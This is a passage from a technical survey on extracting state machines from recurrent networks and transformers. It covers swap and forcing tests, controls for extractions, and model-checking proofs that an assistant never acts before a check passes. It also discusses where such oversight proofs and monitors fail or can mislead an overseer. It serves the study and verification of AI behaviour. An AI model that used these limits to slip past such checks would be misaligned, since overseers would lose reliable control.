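In the one-unit parity network, the hidden value is 0.66 after the string 0 and 0.87 after 00. Both values belong to the state Even, and swapping one for the other leaves every later answer unchanged. After the string 1 the value is −0.66, and replacing either Even value with it reverses every later answer. The test also detects the bad partition with a single cut at 0.5, which put 0.40 and −0.66 in the same region. If that partition were correct, exchanging those two values would not change any later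 answer, but it reverses all of them.

In a forcing test, the tester overwrites the hidden vector with the average vector of a chosen state and checks whether the network then behaves as the machine predicts for that state. The network may never produce this average in normal operation, so unexpected behavior is hard to interpret. Swaps avoid this problem by using vectors that the network has produced. In a recurrent network, a swap replaces all the information carried over from earlier inputs, but a transformer can still attend to earlier positions, which also complicates interventions on latent tokens.

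### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested these ideas on small transformers for which the correct states are known. The training sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. It had four states and six symbols. Every version of the task used the same probabilities of moving between states, but the versions differed in how much the symbols revealed about the state. In the easy version, three of the four states each emit one particular symbol at least 72 per cent of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25 per cent of the time.

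Abdullah X trained five two-layer transformers on each of the easy, medium and hard versions. All 15 predicted the next symbol almost as well as an ideal observer who knows the process. For the extraction, Abdullah X used 800 further sequences, grouping the transformers' internal vectors into four clusters with k-means and using known state labels to find the best match between clusters and states. Abdullah X then fixed the clusters and counted the transitions between them in sequences set aside for the final test. The transition error measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the true ones, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

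| States found in | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, states shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Zero error was probably impossible, because even in the easy version, an ideal observer who sees only the earlier symbols guesses the current state correctly just 56 per cent of the time.

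The easy result of 0.114 is clearly better than the score for shuffled states, which keep their frequencies but lose their order. However, an untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.120 under the same extraction procedure, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The transitions recovered in the easy version are therefore not evidence of anything the network learned. An untrained network still passes information about its input forward, and here much of the state can be inferred from the input.

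The medium version gives better evidence of learning. Training reduced the error by 0.049 on average, and all five trained networks had a lower error than their untrained counterparts. In the hard version, the trained network did no better than random states.

The interventions also had weaker effects as the states became harder to infer. The table shows how much the network's output changed after a swap and how far its output was, after forcing, from the correct output for the chosen state. Both use the same divergence as before.

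| Test | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap from the same state | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap from a different state | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| No forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Forcing with the right state's average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Forcing with a wrong state's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the hard version, forcing moved the output closer to the target, but the wrong average worked about as well as the right one. Without that comparison, the result would have looked like a success.

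Abdullah X also checked whether the recovered states summarise the past. If they do, the current state should help predict the next one, and the state before it should add little. In the easy version, knowing the current state reduced the prediction loss by 0.104, and also knowing the previous state reduced it by another 0.011. In the hard version, even the current state barely helped. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same pattern, with errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466.

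All 15 transformers predicted almost equally well relative to the ideal, but the four-state description fitted some of them much better than others. Those it fitted less well may represent graded beliefs about the state instead of four separate conditions. The experiment is small, and its extraction used the true number of states for k-means and known labels to name the states, neither of which would be available for an unfamiliar network. Abdullah X added the untrained transition control and the second set of probabilities after the main experiment, and says the results support no claim about large language models.

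### Controls for an extraction

Swap tests can also mislead if the tester has too much freedom in choosing what to swap. Researchers often learn a mapping that locates a variable inside a hidden vector, then swap only that part. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. In their experiments with a flexible mapping, language models with random weights passed 100 per cent of swap tests for an algorithm that works out which person in a sentence receives something. The models couldn't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the structure. A tester should therefore choose a simple kind of mapping in advance and also try it on an untrained network.

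Swapping whole hidden vectors needs no such mapping, but the choice of partition can allow the same freedom. If each region is so small that its vectors are nearly identical, swaps within a region change nothing, even when the machine is a poor match for the network. To avoid this, the donor vector should come from a clearly different string, and there should be far fewer states than recorded vectors.

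The table lists comparisons to run on fresh sequences that played no part in building the machine.

| Comparison | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| A machine that always gives the most common answer | High agreement that comes from class imbalance |
| A machine built from the last few input symbols, without the network | States that merely repeat the visible input |
| The same states in shuffled order | Transitions that reflect only how common each state is |
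| The same procedure on an untrained network | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture |
| Repeated extractions with new random samples | A machine that depends on chance |
| Swaps within a state and between states | States that the network does not use |

The untrained control matters most when the machine is meant to show what the network learned, because a similar result from random weights undermines that claim. If the machine is only meant to predict the network, high fidelity on the relevant strings is enough, whether or not the structure came from training.

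## Proving properties of the machine and carrying them back to the network

A safety rule usually has to hold on every input, and a fidelity score can't show that it does. A search of every reachable state can prove that the machine always obeys the rule, and the proof also holds for the network if the machine is a sound abstraction of it.

### Searching for a violation

Suppose someone has extracted a six-state machine from a network that controls an assistant. The network reads five kinds of event (request, pass, fail, retry and go), and after each event it either acts or waits. Any event missing from the table leaves the state unchanged, and the machine acts only in the Acting state.

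| State | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Idle (start) | request → Checking |
| Checking | pass → Cleared; fail → Failed |
| Cleared | go → Acting |
| Failed | retry → Rechecking |
| Rechecking | pass → Cleared; fail → Failed; go → Acting |
| Acting | none |

The rule is that the assistant never acts before the check has passed. Temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events in a form that a program can check, and this one needs a single operator, W, for "weak until":

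(not act) W pass

A run satisfies the formula if the assistant doesn't act before a request first passes the check. If no request ever passes, the assistant must never act. The ordinary "until" would also require a request to pass eventually, so an assistant whose requests all failed would violate the formula even if it never acted.

Nothing after a pass can break this rule, so the search ignores every transition on pass and explores the rest one step at a time.

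1. From Idle, request leads to Checking.
2. From Checking, fail leads to Failed.
3. From Failed, retry leads to Rechecking.
4. From Rechecking, fail leads back to Failed, which the search has already visited, and go leads to Acting.

Reaching the Acting state breaks the rule. The search records how it first reached each state, so it can trace the path back and print the counterexample: request, fail, retry, go. Running the network on these four events shows whether it has the same fault.

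Suppose the network has this fault, but the extraction missed it because nobody tried go straight after retry. The table then lacks the faulty transition, and go leaves the machine in Rechecking. The search visits Idle, Checking, Failed and Rechecking, finds no other states, and so proves that the machine obeys the rule on runs of any length. The proof is correct for the machine, but it is not evidence that the network obeys the rule, because the network still acts after request, fail, retry, go.

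### When the proof carries over

A proof of this kind carries over if the machine simulates the network. To show this, one must pair every hidden state the network can reach with at least one state of the machine, so that three conditions hold.

1. The network's starting vector h₀ pairs with the machine's starting state q₀.
2. If h pairs with q, and an event takes the network from h to h′, then the same event can take the machine from q to some state q′ that pairs with h′.
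3. If h pairs with q and the network acts at h, then the machine acts at q.

Every run of the network then has a matching run of the machine, because the two start in matching states and each step preserves the match. If the network could act before a pass, the machine could do so on the same events. The machine is therefore a sound abstraction for the rule, so if a search finds no such run of the machine, the network has none either.

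The machine with the missing transition fails this test. After the events request, fail and retry, the network's hidden state can pair only with the machine's state Rechecking. The event go then takes the network to a vector at which the network acts, but leaves the machine in a state where the machine waits.

The conditions allow the machine to have runs that the network lacks, so a search may return a spurious counterexample, a violation that occurs in the machine but not in the network. For the one-unit parity network, whether the machine has such extra runs depends on the cut. With a cut at zero, each symbol sends all of a region into a single region, because tanh keeps the sign of its input. The Even and Odd machine therefore simulates the network on strings of any length. With the cut at 0.5, the lower region contains both 0.40, which a 1 sends to −0.66, and −0.66, which a 1 sends to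 0.87. A sound machine therefore needs transitions on 1 from the lower region to both regions. It also has to treat the lower region as accepting, because the network accepts at 0.40. Both of its states then accept, so it can't be used to prove that the network rejects any string.

Extraction methods rarely establish the second condition, because it must hold for every reachable vector paired with a state, and the methods check only one vector per region or a finite set of strings. If vectors in one region move to two different regions on the same symbol, a DFA can record only one of the moves. A sound machine then needs either smaller regions or several possible successors for the same state and symbol.

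### Refining the machine with one rule in view

Extracting the whole machine first wastes effort if an overseer cares about only one rule. In *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues build the rule into L* instead.

1. L* proposes a machine.
2. A model checker looks for a string that the machine accepts and the rule forbids.
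3. If it finds one, the procedure runs the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the procedure stops. If not, L* uses the string to correct the machine.
4. If the machine obeys the rule, the procedure tests random strings, looking for one that the network accepts and the machine rejects. Any such string goes back to L*. If none turns up, the procedure declares the rule satisfied.

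A violation found this way is certain, but a verdict of "satisfied" is only statistical. Since the machine obeys the rule, it rejects every forbidden string. If the network accepts a forbidden string, it therefore disagrees with the machine on that string, and the random test puts a statistical bound on how common such disagreements are. Testing the network directly against the rule on random strings gives the same kind of bound, though model checking finds violations faster.

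The team compared three methods on 30 LSTMs trained on random languages over five letters. They used 138 rules and limited each check to ten minutes.

| Method | Average time | Rules found broken | Average counterexample length | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 444 s | 30 | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
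| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 109 | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most broken rules, so it is worth running as well, but its counterexamples were about ten times as long as the property-directed method's, which makes them harder to learn from. Extracting a machine before checking it did worst, with final machines averaging 319 states, against 26 for the property-directed method. The gap was even wider for seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people. There, the property-directed method needed machines of only two states and found a violation in 0.41 seconds on average, while extracting first took 656 seconds.

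The machine can also show that a violation belongs to a family. One network wrongly accepted abcee, and the machine had a loop on abce. The network accepted every string made of 1 to 100 repetitions of abce followed by an e, all of which are forbidden. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found families like this for 81 of the 109 violations.

The random test in the last step remains the weak point. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), an extended version, notes that checking exactly whether the machine accepts everything the network accepts is generally infeasible. The paper compares three ways of drawing the test strings, with a five-minute limit. Drawing letters at random exposed 94 broken rules, generating strings from the proposed machine exposed 109, and a search guided by the network's scores exposed only 30. A verdict of "satisfied"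 therefore needs a description of how the tester chose the strings.

### Invariants computed from the weights

A proof about the network itself has to use its weights. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) does this with inductive invariants, a standard tool for reasoning about loops in programs. An inductive invariant is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds.

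Their example is a network with one memory unit, which computes

h_t = max(0, h_(t−1) + x_t)

from inputs between −3 and 3. The claim is that its output h_t stays below 16 for the first five steps. The proposed invariant is that the stored value h_(t−1) is at most 3(t − 1). At step 1 the stored value is 0, so the invariant holds. If it holds at step t, the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. The output by step 5 is then at most 15.

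To automate this, Jacoby and colleagues replace the memory unit with an ordinary input that may take any value the invariant allows. This removes the recurrence, so existing tools can search the network for an input that breaks the claim. The replacement allows every memory value the real network reaches and some it never does, so it is a sound abstraction, though not a readable one. If the tool finds no violation, the recurrent network has none within the chosen number of steps. If it finds one, the violation may be spurious, and the procedure tries a tighter invariant.

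The alternative is unrolling, which makes a copy of the network for every time step and checks all the copies together. Unrolling is exact, but the checking time can grow exponentially with the size of the unrolled network. On a small network with 180 steps, the invariant method took 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

The main test used six networks that identify a speaker from sound features. Jacoby and colleagues tried to prove that changing each input number by at most 0.01 would never lift the runner-up speaker above the top one. They succeeded in 67 per cent of 2,850 cases, which ran for 2 to 20 steps with inputs held constant over time before the change. The other cases are undecided, since the network may be vulnerable or the invariant may have been too loose. The method proved fewer cases over longer runs because its bounds grow linearly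 with time, while the real values typically level off. The networks were simple recurrent ones with ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), not LSTMs or GRUs.

Smoother activation functions such as tanh need approximate bounds, whose errors build up from step to step. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce the error by splitting the range of a unit's input and treating each part separately. Each split multiplies the number of subproblems, so they split only at the time steps that matter most for the claim. Their method verified more cases than the same bounds without splitting.

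The same tools could check an extracted machine. For each state and event, the tool would search for a counterexample, which is a vector in that state's region that the event sends outside the next state's region. The six-state machine needs 30 such queries, plus one for each waiting state to confirm that the network never acts there. Each query covers a single step, so the network doesn't have to be unrolled. If no query finds a counterexample and the starting vector lies in the starting region, the machine simulates the network. The tools handle regions with flat boundaries most easily, so the cuts used by Wickramasinghe and colleagues would suit them. The likely difficulty is that a region also contains vectors that the network never produces, and a query can return one of these as a counterexample.

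### Exact proofs about register automata

For numeric data, *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more expressive machine, the register automaton, and proves more about it. A register automaton has finitely many states and a few registers that store earlier inputs. It needs only one register to recognise strictly increasing sequences, because it can store each number and check that the next one is larger.

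Their checker determines whether any small change to a given sequence alters the automaton's answer. For the sequence 1, 3, 4, the smallest change to the last number that alters the answer is from 4 to 3, a change of size 1. There are infinitely many numbers to try, but the checker can find the smallest change, or get as close to it as desired, using a finite list of values made up of the numbers in the sequence, the constants in the automaton, and a few others. It builds a graph of the possible runs over these values, with the size of each change as a distance, and finds the shortest path to a different answer. The altered sequence may be longer or shorter than the original. Checking takes polynomial time for a fixed number of registers.

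The proof covers only the automaton. To relate it to the network, Hong and colleagues compare the two on 600 fresh sequences and reject the automaton if they disagree on more than 30. For each sequence on which the two agree, they also use the checker to look for changes that alter the automaton's answer. If such a change also alters the network's answer, the network is certainly sensitive to it. Otherwise, the change is spurious and the automaton goes back for another round of learning. An accepted automaton agrees with the network on at least 90 per cent of sequences from the same source, with 95 per cent confidence for a single round. But the procedure allows ten rounds, for which the same argument guarantees only 50 per cent confidence overall. Drawing about 460 more sequences per round would restore the overall confidence to 95 per cent.

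Of 190 combinations of task, network and type of change, 142 ended with a confirmed weakness in the network, 38 with an accepted automaton and 10 without a verdict. The procedure discarded 1,837 spurious changes before reaching these verdicts. Even when the procedure accepts an automaton, the network may change its answer near a sequence where the automaton doesn't.

| Method | If it finds no violation | Networks tested | Time |
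|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed verification (Khmelnitsky and colleagues) | Violations are probably rare among strings like those tested | LSTMs with up to 600 units in each of up to four layers | 21 s on average |
| Invariants (Jacoby and colleagues) | None exists within the chosen number of steps and range of inputs | About 220 units, with 2 to 8 memory units in each recurrent layer | Median 5 s, longest 95 minutes |
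| Register automata (Hong and colleagues) | The automaton is stable near most sequences, and usually agrees with the network | LSTMs with up to 256 units in each of up to four layers; transformers with up to six layers | Median 3 minutes, longest 28 |

### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm can answer every question about a recurrent network, so better engineering will not remove every obstacle. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units that give each string a weight. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such networks, whether the two give the same weight to every string. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended this to comparing such a network with a weighted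 automaton. They also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a DFA accepts some string to which the network gives a weight above a cutoff. An overseer who describes the forbidden strings with a DFA therefore has no algorithm that can always decide whether the network gives any of them a weight above the cutoff.

These results assume exact arithmetic and strings of unlimited length, which let a network run any computer program by storing the program's entire memory in the digits of the network's hidden state. A general method for checking such networks would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Proofs about particular networks are still possible, and the parity network has a very short one.

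Approximate comparison can be easier. If the network and the automaton each assign strings probabilities that sum to 1, a program can list strings until the unlisted ones have almost no total probability under either model. The two models' probabilities for any unlisted string can then differ by no more than that small amount. The list may be far too long to compute, and Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that approximating the largest difference is NP-hard even for strings of bounded length.

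Finite precision makes exact comparison decidable because it limits the network to finitely many hidden states, though still far too many to list. It also introduces rounding errors, which a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover.

Limiting string length also makes the problem decidable, because a program can try every string. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴ strings of length ten with an alphabet of 28 symbols, and about 10⁴⁷ with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Unrolling the network avoids listing them, but checking the unrolled network is NP-complete even for ReLU units and simple linear claims.

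### Language models checked through their outputs

If a task has few states, model checking can work without extracting a machine from the model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, tested small open language models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, in three toy environments. At each step, their program describes the current situation in a fixed prompt, and the language model replies with an action. Because the language model has no memory of earlier steps and a fixed random seed makes it give the same reply to the same prompt, the program needs to query it only once for each reachable situation. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of a bad outcome.

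In one environment, the model has to cross a slippery four-by-four grid without falling through a hole. Four of the five models fell in with a probability of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional agent trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but it reached only four cells, which must be the top row given the layout of the holes. An overseer who checked only for bad outcomes would approve this model, even though it never reached the goal in the opposite corner.

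The largest completed check had 691 states and took 11 minutes. Querying the models took most of the time, and one model that writes out its reasoning took over four hours on a problem with 17 states.

These results are exact because the program queried the model in every situation that could arise, so no transition is missing. They apply to one model with one prompt template, one seed and one way of reading the replies, in an environment whose rules are fully known. Rewording the prompt would require a new check. The method would work unchanged on a model that reasons in hidden vectors, but it would reveal nothing about those vectors.

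The same team's *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities, to check the text a model may write after a given opening. Each possible text is a state. At every step, the program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a cap. It assigns the remaining probability to a single end state, which it doesn't examine further.

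The study used four short openings and looked 2 to 10 tokens ahead. After "The player won because", Mistral 7B's text leaned towards male terms within five tokens with a probability of at least 0.0365, and towards female terms with a probability of at least 0.0030. The check for female terms had 260,351 states and took about 13 hours in total. After the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma 7B closely followed the original for five tokens with a probability of at least 0.33, and Gemma 2B did so with a probability of at least 0.06.

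These figures are minimums because the unexamined text may contain more cases. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the program might follow only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the probability over five tokens. One check looked ten tokens ahead with a threshold of 60 per cent, so it could have covered as little as 0.6 per cent, or less if the cap applied first. A reported probability of zero therefore doesn't show that a model never writes a certain kind of text. A sound check would treat the unexamined end state as a possible violation, and with thresholds like these it could seldom rule anything out.

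## Extraction from transformers, which have no recurrent state

If two strings lead a recurrent network to the same hidden state, it must process any continuation of them identically. This isn't true of a transformer's final vector. A transformer can attend to all the earlier symbols at every step, so its final vector only has to contain the information needed for the current output.

A transformer that accepts only strings with no 000 should accept both 1 and 10, and its final vector could be identical for the two. Appending 00 to each gives 100, which it should accept, and 1000, which it should reject. The transformer can get both right because it rereads the earlier symbols, whereas a recurrent network with identical vectors for 1 and 10 would have to get one wrong.

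This is a problem for the partition-based search of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, which sometimes has to split a region to separate two vectors. It can't do that if the vectors are identical.

### Two ways to adapt L*

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) takes the activations just before the output layer as the state. A Moore machine is a finite automaton that gives each state a label from any finite set, not just "accept" or "reject". A transformer has no step function to serve as δ, because it maps a whole string to a final vector in one pass. Following a transition therefore requires appending a symbol and rerunning the transformer on the whole string.

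Their transformers had one layer, with 16 numbers per position. They trained three on each of seven languages over 0 and 1, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. In the main experiment, the transformers had to output the state of the correct machine after every symbol. This largely avoids the problem of identical vectors, since different states require different outputs.

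For five of the languages, including brackets nested to depth two, all three extractions recovered the correct machine in at most 0.3 seconds. On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and scored 46 per cent on the last ten positions. Two of the three extractions still returned the correct parity machine, within a quarter of a second. On average, the machines extracted for parity agreed with their transformers on only 50 per cent of the last ten positions. The search had evidently stopped while it was still comparing short strings, which the transformers got right.

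Extraction revealed more when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted strings. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the transformers scored 0 per cent on the test, and the extracted machines agreed with them 100 per cent of the time. The machines lacked the "garbage" state, which a correct machine enters when a string breaks the rule and then cannot leave. No training string led to that state. A network trained only on permitted behaviour might also have no internal state for a violation.

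Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, trained small versions of BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string and classifies it. They treated its final vector for a marker at the start of the input as the state. They then trained a recurrent network to give the same classifications and to end each string with a vector similar to BERT's, and used L* to extract a DFA from this stand-in. In the test sets, about half the strings were accepted and half rejected, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

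| Language | Transformer correct | Stand-in agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Brackets to depth 4 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Tomita 5 | 53% | 78% | 76% |
| Tomita 6 | 50% | 53% | 76% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 48% | 65% | 69% |
| Binary multiples of 5 | 51% | 70% | 72% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |

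The parity row is strange. If the DFA agrees with the transformer on nearly every string and the stand-in agrees with it on half, the DFA must disagree with the stand-in it was extracted from on about half of them. The DFA may agree so often with the transformer because the transformer gave every string the same answer, which a one-state machine would match. For Tomita 6, the DFA and the stand-in must disagree on at least 23 per cent of strings.

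Training the stand-in on classifications alone, without matching the vectors, lowered the DFA's agreement with the transformer from 76 to 51 per cent on Tomita 6 and from 97 to 93 per cent on Tomita 3. But the stand-in can't always match the vectors exactly and still classify every string correctly. The transformer may have identical vectors for two strings but classify them differently once the same symbols are added to both. A recurrent network that copied those vectors would classify both longer strings the same way, so it would get one of them wrong.

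For languages that the transformers learned poorly, the DFAs had around 30 states, though fewer than ten would normally be enough. Zhang, Wei and Sun interpret this as a sign of memorisation. It may be, but L* also adds states whenever a network makes scattered mistakes.

Adriaensen and Maene object that the stand-in is unnecessary and that the extracted states correspond to the stand-in's vectors, not the transformer's. This is a serious drawback for an overseer who wants to monitor the transformer's internal states. Someone who only wants to predict the transformer's answers can avoid both adaptations by using L* with conformance testing.

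### Getting the right state without stepping through the others

A transformer can report the correct state after every symbol without computing each state from the one before. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and the input lists four rearrangements:

1. Swap the first two.
2. Swap the last two.
3. Move the first to the end.
4. Swap the first two.

Carried out in order, these produce BAC, BCA, CAB and ACB. An associative scan combines the rearrangements before applying them. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap the outer two. Applying these two combined moves to ABC gives BCA and then ACB, the correct final order. The method works because rearrangements are associative, meaning that how they are grouped doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same.

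A transformer can do this at every position at once, with each layer doubling the number of steps covered.

| Position | After one layer | After two layers | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | step 1 | BAC |
| 2 | steps 1–2 | steps 1–2 | BCA |
| 3 | steps 2–3 | steps 1–3 | CAB |
| 4 | steps 3–4 | steps 1–4 | ACB |

Position 4 computes its answer by combining the result for steps 1–2, taken from position 2, with its own record of steps 3–4. It never uses position 3's result, CAB, so in an ideal scan, overwriting CAB would leave the answer at position 4 unchanged. In a recurrent network, overwriting the result at position 3 would change every later answer. A DFA could therefore predict all of this transformer's outputs but misrepresent how it computes them.

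The same trick works for any finite automaton, because each symbol defines a mapping from old states to new ones, and these mappings can be combined in the same way. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. A single layer can compute parity, for example, by using attention to count the 1s and checking whether the count is even. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned these shortcuts through ordinary training, but the shortcuts often failed on unfamiliar inputs, including longer ones.

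A small network is enough for a simulation of this kind. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction with r + 2 layers for inputs of up to 2^r − 1 symbols. By its formula, a transformer with 12 layers and 60 numbers per position could run the six-state assistant from the previous section on any sequence of up to 1,023 events.

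Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the scan in trained language models. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, mostly starting from pretrained versions, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. A scan of this length needs seven layers. To trace the computation, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the model's answer. They then restored the original vectors in one layer, from the first position up to a chosen one, and checked whether the original answer came back. The stretch of positions they had to restore grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as it would in a scan. They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, in which the stretch would grow by one position per layer.

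Some models used a variant that first works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which narrows down the possible orders, and then finds the rest with something like a scan. Two training runs that differed only in the order of their data could produce different mechanisms. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed sharply. Models with the plain scan generally stayed accurate on longer strings, while those with the variant still got the even-or-odd part right at lengths where they got the order wrong. Extraction from short strings could therefore return the same machine for two models that use different mechanisms and fail differently on longer strings. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they found are necessary signs of these mechanisms but don't prove that the models use them.

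Long inputs remain difficult for some current models. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one. Changing the architecture can help. A transformer with a built-in scan, described in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025), tracked rearrangements of five objects with few errors on sequences much longer than its training sequences.

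### When the model writes its states down

A transformer that writes each intermediate state as text behaves much more like an ordinary state machine. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a GPT-2-style model on three tasks with 60 states each, including addition modulo 60. The model read the whole input, then wrote the state after each step. It could compute the next state from just the last written state and the next input item.

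The team found that different neurons in the late layers respond to different states. In the last layer, they could assign 90 per cent of the neurons to particular states. Two prompts activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different ones if they didn't. These findings are correlations, and they need the same controls as any other extracted states, including Abdullah X's comparison with an untrained transformer.

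Tampering with the written states gives more direct evidence. Errors in older states had almost no effect on the next one. An error in the latest state cut accuracy to 1.7 per cent, so the model clearly depended on that state. But guessing would give the same accuracy, one in 60. A stronger test would check whether the model produces the state that should follow from the wrong one.

The model kept its state in different places depending on its training data. After training on examples with errors in the latest written state, its accuracy on such cases rose to 89.6 per cent. The team suggests that the model recovers the correct state from vectors at earlier positions. When the training examples skipped some steps, probes could read the next three states from the model's vectors before it had written any of them. So an overseer can't assume that the written state is the whole state, even when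 the model writes one at every step.

The learned machine also had a length limit. After training on sequences of up to 20 steps, the model got 99 per cent of 20-step sequences right, 53 per cent of 23-step ones and none of the 30-step ones. An LSTM scored 100 per cent throughout. Transformers that looped their layers or used "pause" tokens instead of written states worked on longer sequences than a standard transformer, but also failed as length increased.

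### Training a transformer to have discrete states

Another approach changes the transformer so that its internal values are easier to extract. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) forced the vector after each observation to take one of 1,000 values, called codes. Their transformer explored a simulated room of 15 by 20 squares, many of which looked alike because there were only four different observations. They then mapped the room by counting how often each action led from one code to another.

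A model trained to predict only the next observation could give the same code to different squares with identical neighbours. That code was enough to predict the next observation but not later ones, which is the problem of identical vectors again. Training the model to predict three observations ahead, or to predict the next code, made it separate such squares, and the maps were nearly correct. Predicting three observations ahead still can't guarantee separation if the squares differ only in what lies more than three steps away.

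Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, placed similar bottlenecks throughout existing models. Each replaces a vector with the sum of the k most similar codes from a learned list, and further training adapts the model to the loss of detail. They tested this with a four-layer transformer and a state machine with 100 states, each with ten possible successors. In the version they studied most closely, k was 1. Some codes corresponded to individual states with an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. Replacing one state's codes with another's, across several layers, made the model predict the second state's successors.

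| 100-state task | Next-token accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| One code per bottleneck, attention only | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| One code per bottleneck, all blocks | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| 128 codes per bottleneck, all blocks | 46.4% | 95.8% |

The model with the clearest states therefore followed the machine's rules much less reliably, though its next-token accuracy barely fell. In a language model with 410 million parameters, using eight codes per attention head reduced next-token accuracy from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, which is about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

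Discrete values also don't guarantee a small machine. The version with one code per bottleneck has 20 bottlenecks with 10,000 codes each, which allows up to 10^80 combinations at every position. Attention can still read the earlier positions as well. Codes can help a person find and change a state, but a model checker would need a much smaller transition system.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more restrictive design, the Discrete Transformer, which stores separate numbers instead of mixing many features in one vector. Each attention head copies one number from a single position, and each small calculation unit typically combines two numbers. Training starts with soft choices among the possible inputs and gradually makes them all-or-nothing. The team then identifies what each head copies, such as the previous input or the largest recent one, searches for a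 short formula that matches each calculation unit, and combines the results into a Python program.

For the parity of the last two bits, the program simplifies to

y_t = x_t + x_(t−1) − 2x_t x_(t−1)

which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks, against 21 for MIPS, the earlier method for recurrent networks. They scored 99 per cent on binary addition, 98 per cent on balanced parentheses, 67 per cent on a division task and 2 per cent on a simulation of magnetic motion. They also closely fitted five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't handle. The team had left out tasks whose rules its formula search couldn't express, so these success rates don't apply to algorithmic tasks in general.

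This design limits what the model can compute. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that it may need more layers as the input grows for tasks that carry a state forward or combine many positions. They tested only small models on simple tasks, and nobody has shown that a useful language model can work under these restrictions.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small GPT-2-style transformers without requiring a special architecture. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They first translate the whole network into a program, and this translation is exact if certain scaling operations in the network are linear. The program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they remove every part that has little effect on the output. They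 count a program as faithful if it matches the network's predictions at every tested position on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

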